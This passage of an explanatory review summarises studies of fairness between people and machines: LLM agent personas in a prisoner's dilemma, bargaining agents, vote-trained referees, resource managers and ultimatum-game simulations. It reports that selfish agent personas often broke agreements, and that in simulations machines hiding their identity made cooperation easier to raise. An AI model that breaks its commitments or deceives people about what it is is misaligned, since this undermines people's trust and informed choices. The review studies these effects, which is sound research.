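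Agreements to cooperate were common with every kind of partner, and most common with the fair agents. The cooperative agents consistently kept their agreements, the fair agents occasionally broke theirs, and the selfish agents often did. Human readers of the agents' written reasoning found that the fair agents broke agreements mostly to avoid risk or inequality. Students broke promises to the fair agents more often than promises to one another, but less often than promises to the other agents.

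Wang and colleagues also found that students cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises, and less with agents that broke none or many. The researchers describe this result as a correlation. It may only reflect differences between the three personas, because the comparison pools them and the agents that never broke a promise were largely the cooperative ones. The result therefore doesn't establish that a machine should lie occasionally.

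The fairness formulas do not easily explain why people cooperated less with the more reliable partner. A person with a fixed guilt weight should be at least as willing to cooperate with a partner who always cooperates as with one who sometimes defects, because with the first she runs no risk of falling behind. In the running game, a person who values her partner's points may instead exploit the partner who always cooperates. But she would then be most generous to the selfish agents, and students cooperated with those least.

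Wang and colleagues suggest that people are willing to cooperate with a partner who, like another person, would stop cooperating if they did not cooperate in return, though they accept that their design does not test this directly. People may instead have been doing what they thought was normal. The students' guesses about how often other students cooperated predicted their own cooperation better than anything else in the survey. Those guesses were highest among students paired with fair agents, whereas students paired with cooperative agents were divided over whether others would cooperate in return or exploit the agent. This fits the formula in which people care about doing what seems right, since exploiting a partner may seem more acceptable if everybody else is doing it.

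Students cooperated less with the cooperative agents than with other students, even though they had rated the agents as more trustworthy and likeable. They had also rated the agents above humans for agency, meaning the ability to act and take responsibility, so they do not seem to have dismissed them as mere tools.

This helps reconcile the experiment with the one on Coins. In both, people liked machines that tried to maximise the joint payoff. But the Coins study measured whom people wanted to play with, while Wang and colleagues measured how people treated their partners. A partner who never takes anything is an attractive choice even for someone who plans to exploit it. A designer who relied on user ratings would therefore favour the cooperative agent without learning that people took advantage of it.

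### Fair behaviour without a model of the partner

None of these machines estimated how much its partner cared about fairness.

| Game | What the machine maximised | What it worked out about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated games and the Block Dilemma | Its own payoff | How she had been playing, and whether she kept to her proposals |
| Coins | Its own points, or the sum of both players' points | Nothing explicitly |
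| Bargaining (the fair agent) | The product of both sides' points | Which items she valued, and which known strategy she resembled |
| Prisoner's dilemma with messages | Whatever its persona implied | Whatever GPT-4 took from her messages and past results |

The bargaining agents came closest, because they inferred their partner's private values. But they inferred only how much she valued books, hats and balls, and assumed that she wanted as many points as possible. They would have made the same opening offer to someone who hated being behind as to someone who didn't mind. Li and colleagues measured each person's social value orientation with a questionnaire, but only after the last game, when the agents could no longer use it.

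The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a machine that maximises Ann's own utility, including her envy and guilt, because they test machines that count both sides' payoffs or have their own fairness preference. S# does neither, and when it behaves fairly, it is because a fair deal is the best one it can get. With the silent robot, it often reached no deal.

These studies also do not isolate fairness as the reason for a machine's success. The fair bargaining agent pursued a different goal from the competitive ones, but the researchers also used a different method to build its final player from the trained strategies. The fair persona changed both how GPT-4 played and what it wrote, and students found its messages clearer and more courteous than those of other students. To separate the effect of the play from that of the messages, an experiment would have to give the same messages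 to agents that then played differently.

### Who received the machine's points

None of the five articles mentions anyone who received the machine's winnings. Participants might have been kinder to the machines if they had known that the winnings would go to a person, as participants were in von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis's experiment.

This makes the main result of the experiment with language models more impressive. Students cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other students, even though only with other students could they be sure that a real person would get the money. It also makes the students who exploited the cooperative agents look less bad, because they took nothing from anyone if nobody received the agents' points.

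The right measure of the bargaining results also depends on who received the agents' points. If people received them, the measure is the average of the two sides, and the fair agent did slightly worse than a human partner (6.69 against 6.93). If no one did, only the person's own points count. The fair agent's partners earned 7.39, somewhat more than the 6.93 people earned with each other, but an agent acting only for them would have given them all 10. Likewise, the robot in the Block Dilemma may have competed with people for blocks that benefited no one once the robot had them.

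## What should a machine maximise when several people are affected?

Most of the machines described so far deal with one person at a time. A machine that heats a shared house or divides a grant affects several people, who may disagree about what is fair. If it maximises one person's utility, it imposes that person's idea of fairness on everyone else.

Suppose a machine has to pick one drink for Ann and Ben to share, and knows how much each would enjoy it:

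| Drink | Ann | Ben | Sum | Product | Worse-off person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 40 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 11 | 15 | 44 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 | 24 | 2 | 10 |

If Ann and Ben both have an α and a β of 0.5, Ann prefers drink 2 and Ben prefers drink 3. They have the same attitude to inequality but disagree because she is behind and he is ahead. Adding their utilities would count some concerns twice, as described earlier, so the machine needs another rule.

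### How people choose for others

The numbers in the table come from *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020). Americans recruited online each made 20 choices of drinks for two hotel guests. The researchers worked out which of four rules best fitted each participant's choices: pleasing the happier guest as much as possible (drink 4), maximising the sum (drink 3), helping the worse-off guest (drink 2) or minimising the gap (drink 1).

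| Situation | Happier guest | Sum | Worse-off guest | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant is the manager | 8% | 3% | 83% | 6% |
| A robot is the manager | 14% | 17% | 63% | 6% |
| Participant is a guest, but does not know which one | 27% | 18% | 48% | 6% |

Helping the worse-off guest was the most common rule in every group. Each group had only 33 to 36 people, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

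The last row imitates a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if a "veil of ignorance" hid their own place in it. Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off, while Harsanyi thought they would maximise the average. Gates and colleagues found that participants who might receive either drink moved somewhat towards Harsanyi's view. They talked less about fairness and more as if they were gambling. One wrote that "one of us might as well be very happy". But nobody received anything, and people might gamble less with real money.

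When participants served two or three drinks in a row, they seemed to keep a running total of each guest's enjoyment rather than simply pleasing one guest and then the other. Their choices fitted the worse-off rule better when the researchers applied it to these totals than when they applied it to each drink separately. A machine that deals with the same people repeatedly should probably keep a running total too.

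People sometimes go beyond helping the worse-off and level down, choosing an equal outcome that leaves everyone with less. Gates and colleagues cite an experiment by Herreiner and Puppe (2007) in which participants divided items among three people. Participants preferred a division worth 45 to each person over one worth 48, 60 and 52, even though they had nothing to gain from the choice. Gates and colleagues suggest that participants may have missed the better option because they had to add up the values of several items.

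In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared maximising the sum of people's benefits with maximising the product, which they present as a "contractualist" rule, meaning one based on what everybody could agree to. Participants chose the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three equally large groups. For example, one proposal might save one group $1 per medical visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another saved all three groups $51 each. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

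When the two rules disagreed, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% the sum. Charts made the preference for the product stronger. Even when the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area on the chart, 76% of answers matched the product and 12% the sum. Without charts, only 42% of answers matched the best proposal in cases where the rules agreed, so a lot of people must have struggled with the numbers alone.

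Moore and colleagues also report that people preferred the product to the worst-off rule when the two disagreed. Their main scenarios are a poor test of this, because every group gained 1, 51 or 101. A proposal that gives any group only 1 has a product of at most 10,201, while one that gives every group at least 51 has a product of at least 132,651. The product is therefore never higher for a proposal that is worse for the worst-off group, and the two rules can differ only when proposals tie on that group's gain. The two rules rank drinks 2 and 3 differently, but Gates and colleagues did not test the product. Both studies count against maximising the sum, but they don't establish whether people prefer the product or the worst-off rule.

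The word "compromise" may also have mattered, since it suggests that everyone should get something. The choice of rule often makes no difference. Maximising the sum and maximising the product gave different results in 17% of randomly generated scenarios, and in 0.7% to 15% of cases in three existing datasets.

### Letting people vote

A designer could avoid choosing a rule by training a machine to find one that people will vote for. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tried this with a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, four players received coins and decided how many to put into a common pot. One player always received 10 coins, and the other three received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the group. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6, and a "referee" divided it.

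The researchers compared three standard ways of dividing the pot. Suppose the richer player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while three poorer players have 4 coins each and contribute all of them. The pot grows to 27.2 coins.

| How the referee divides the pot | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

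Each scheme has a weakness. Equal division creates the usual public goods dilemma, so people contribute less as the game goes on. Paying in proportion to coins contributed removes the dilemma, because everyone gets back 1.6 times what they gave, but it preserves the initial inequality. The third scheme rewards people for how much they contribute relative to what they have. In the first experiment, it quickly led poorer players to contribute more, but not richer players, perhaps because they often lost money by contributing.

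To find a more popular scheme, Koster and colleagues collected data from about 4,000 people and trained neural networks to imitate them. Each network predicted a player's next contribution from what everyone had contributed and received so far. These virtual players also voted, following the logit rule with a sensitivity of 1.4. A player's score for a scheme was the amount she received from the pot divided by the coins she started each round with, and a scheme's advantage was its score minus the other scheme's. The researchers chose this measure because it had best predicted real votes in their pilot studies.

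They then used reinforcement learning to train another network as the referee. Its inputs were how much each player had and how much each contributed in the current round, and its output was each player's share of the pot. Its reward was the number of votes it won from the virtual players against the third scheme, which had beaten the other standard schemes in simulated elections.

The referee learned to pay people roughly according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. This helped poorer players and penalised free riding. The referee favoured poorer players partly because of how the virtual players voted. One coin adds 0.5 to the score of a player who starts with 2 coins but only 0.1 to the score of a player who starts with 10, so giving it to the poorer player wins more support.

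New groups of people then played ten rounds under each of two referees, without knowing who or what they were, and voted for the one they wanted for a final set of rounds. The trained referee won overall against every rival:

| Rival | Votes for the trained referee |
|---|---|
| Equal division | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction contributed | 54.5% |
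| Referee trained with simulated selfish players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

When the poorer players had only 2 or 4 coins, it got 47.4% of the votes against the third scheme, which is too close to half to show that voters preferred either scheme.

The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. They responded less to contributions than the network did, and gave too little to poorer players who had contributed a large share of what they had. The network had practised far more, training for thousands of rounds against the same model of voters.

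### Do votes measure what people consider fair?

People may vote for a scheme because they think it is fair or because it pays them more. In the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), participants voted for one of two referees and then answered seven questions about them. By far the best predictor of a vote was which referee the voter thought would leave her personally better off. Voters also tended to choose the referee they considered fairer, but the preprint concludes that voting was "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested".

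A vote also doesn't show how much each person cares. Suppose Ann, Ben and a third person, Cara, choose between two options. The first gives Ann and Ben 6 points each and Cara 0, and the second gives all three 5. If they care only about points, the first option wins by two votes to one, even though Ann and Ben each gain only 1 point from it and Cara loses 5. The sum, the product and the worst-off rule all favour the second option.

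Guilt can change the result. Fehr and Schmidt's formula averages Ann's penalties over the two other people, so the first option is worth 6 − 3β to her, and she votes for the equal split if her β is above 1/3. If either she or Ben votes for the equal split, it wins. The average β that Nunnari and Pozzi found is just below that threshold. Ann would vote the same way with a β of 0.34 or 0.9, so a single election reveals very little about the weights. Votes can also express envy or spite, and a machine that counts them cannot leave those motives out.

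Koster and colleagues did remove the incentive to vote tactically, a common distortion, by choosing the scheme through a lottery weighted by votes. A scheme that got three votes out of four had a 75% chance of being used. Under the same lottery, Cara would keep a one-in-three chance of the equal split even if she lost the vote.

They recognise that maximising votes could lead to a "tyranny of the majority". They consider this less of a problem in their game because the poorer players outnumber the richer one, as in most societies. If the poor were a minority, a machine with the same objective might treat them badly. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective. Somebody would then have to decide which protections to add, although the vote was meant to keep designers from having to make such choices.

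The referee trained with simulated selfish players, for example, neglected the richer player and gave most of the pot to the other three. The richer player soon stopped contributing, so everyone lost, and the scheme was unpopular even among groups with the most unequal starting amounts. The richer player could protect herself by withholding money that the others needed, but a minority with nothing to withhold would not have that protection.

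Votes are therefore better evidence of which scheme people will accept than of what they consider fair. Asking people who have no stake, as Gates and colleagues did, removes self-interest, but those people lose nothing by answering carelessly. A designer could use both methods, for instance by letting those affected vote only among schemes that uninvolved people have judged fair.

Koster and colleagues also reject "AI government". They want people to decide whether to adopt a scheme a machine designed. They leave open whether players would have trusted the referee if they had known it was a machine.

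### Maximising the total instead of votes

An overlapping group of researchers later trained a machine to maximise money instead of votes (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*). The machine managed a common pool that started at its maximum of 200 units and could run out. In each round, the machine gave some units to four players, who kept what they wanted and returned the rest. Returned units grew by 40%. The machine's objective was the total that the players kept over the whole game.

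Simple rules did badly. When the manager divided the pool equally, people free-rode, and only 5% of games lasted 40 rounds. When it gave people shares in proportion to what they had just returned, 60% of games lasted that long, but never with all four players still active. Anyone who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, so they had nothing to return and could never rejoin.

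The trained manager gave people about 150% more in total than the proportional rule did, and distributed it more equally. Its games lasted 40 rounds 65% of the time, and all four players were still active in more than half of those games. It shared fairly evenly when the pool was large and became stricter as the pool shrank. It cut off free riders for a few rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back.

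Keeping everyone in the game raised the total, because players who had been shut out could not return anything. The machine therefore did this without being trained to value equality. Maximising the total will not favour equality in every setting. In Cleanup, for instance, groups of agents that maximised the total often left one agent to do all the work.

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates the manager. It divides a share w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what people last returned, with

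w = (pool/200)²².

The simple rule divides a full pool equally. When the pool holds 190 units, it divides only about a third equally, and at 150 almost none. With human players, the rule produced about as much money as the trained manager did, with less inequality. A retrained manager later earned players more than the rule did, but again with more inequality.

Players nevertheless rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. So the scheme that maximises the total can differ from the one players most approve of, even when everyone is playing for money. But the explanations may account for some of the preference. Players under the simple rule read how it worked, while those under the trained manager read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. To find out whether people liked the rule or its explanation, researchers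 would have to describe the trained manager's behaviour just as clearly.

The same approach has other uses. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) review work on using machine learning to design auctions and tax policies.

### Fair machines among people

These referees and managers had power over everyone's money. A machine without such power might still influence how people treat each other by playing the same games. The evidence for this comes from simulations in which the "people" are simple programs, without guilt or envy, that tend to copy whoever is earning more.

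Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023) simulated the ultimatum game in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*. Without machines, people who know nothing about their partners learn to offer almost nothing and accept almost anything. The researchers then added machines, which accounted for about a tenth of each person's interactions. These machines were more likely to accept higher offers, and when proposing, they offered each person the minimum that person would accept. People could therefore gain both by offering more and by demanding more.

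The simulations had three possible outcomes. In one, everybody became fairer. In another, the machines had no lasting effect. In the third, people made fair offers to the machines and accepted fair offers from them, but refused each other's offers. This can happen because the machines always reward people for demanding more, but reward them for offering more only up to a point. People then demand more than any of them will offer. Cimpeanu and Stewart found that they could prevent this outcome by making the machines reject offers below about half.

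These results assume that people do not know which partners are machines. The researchers also modelled people who sometimes know and change their offers and demands in response, and found that machines could often get the best results without deception. But in a repeated game about helping others at a cost, deception made it easier to increase cooperation.

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) describes another simulation, with 100 human proposers, 100 human responders, and machines that either only made offers or only responded to them. Proposers could offer half or 10%, and responders could insist on half or accept either offer. Machines that refused low offers spread fairness much more effectively than machines that always offered half, because refusals make low offers less profitable. A machine that always offers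 half pays people the same whether they insist on half or accept anything, so it gives them no reason to insist.

The number of strict machines needed depended on how people copied each other. One was enough when people copied almost at random, probably because it never changed its strategy while everyone else drifted. When people almost always copied whoever earned more, it took about 58, more than a third of all responders. Fewer machines were needed when they were proposers that offered half only to people who insisted on it, but Song and colleagues assumed that these machines knew in advance what each person would accept.

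In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, most offers from real people were already between 40% and 50%, so strict machines would have less to correct. Every refusal would also cost a human proposer up to 90% of the money, even if nobody received the machine's share. Song and colleagues' proposers make the same offer to everyone, but people who could recognise the machines might learn to offer them half and go on offering each other 10%.
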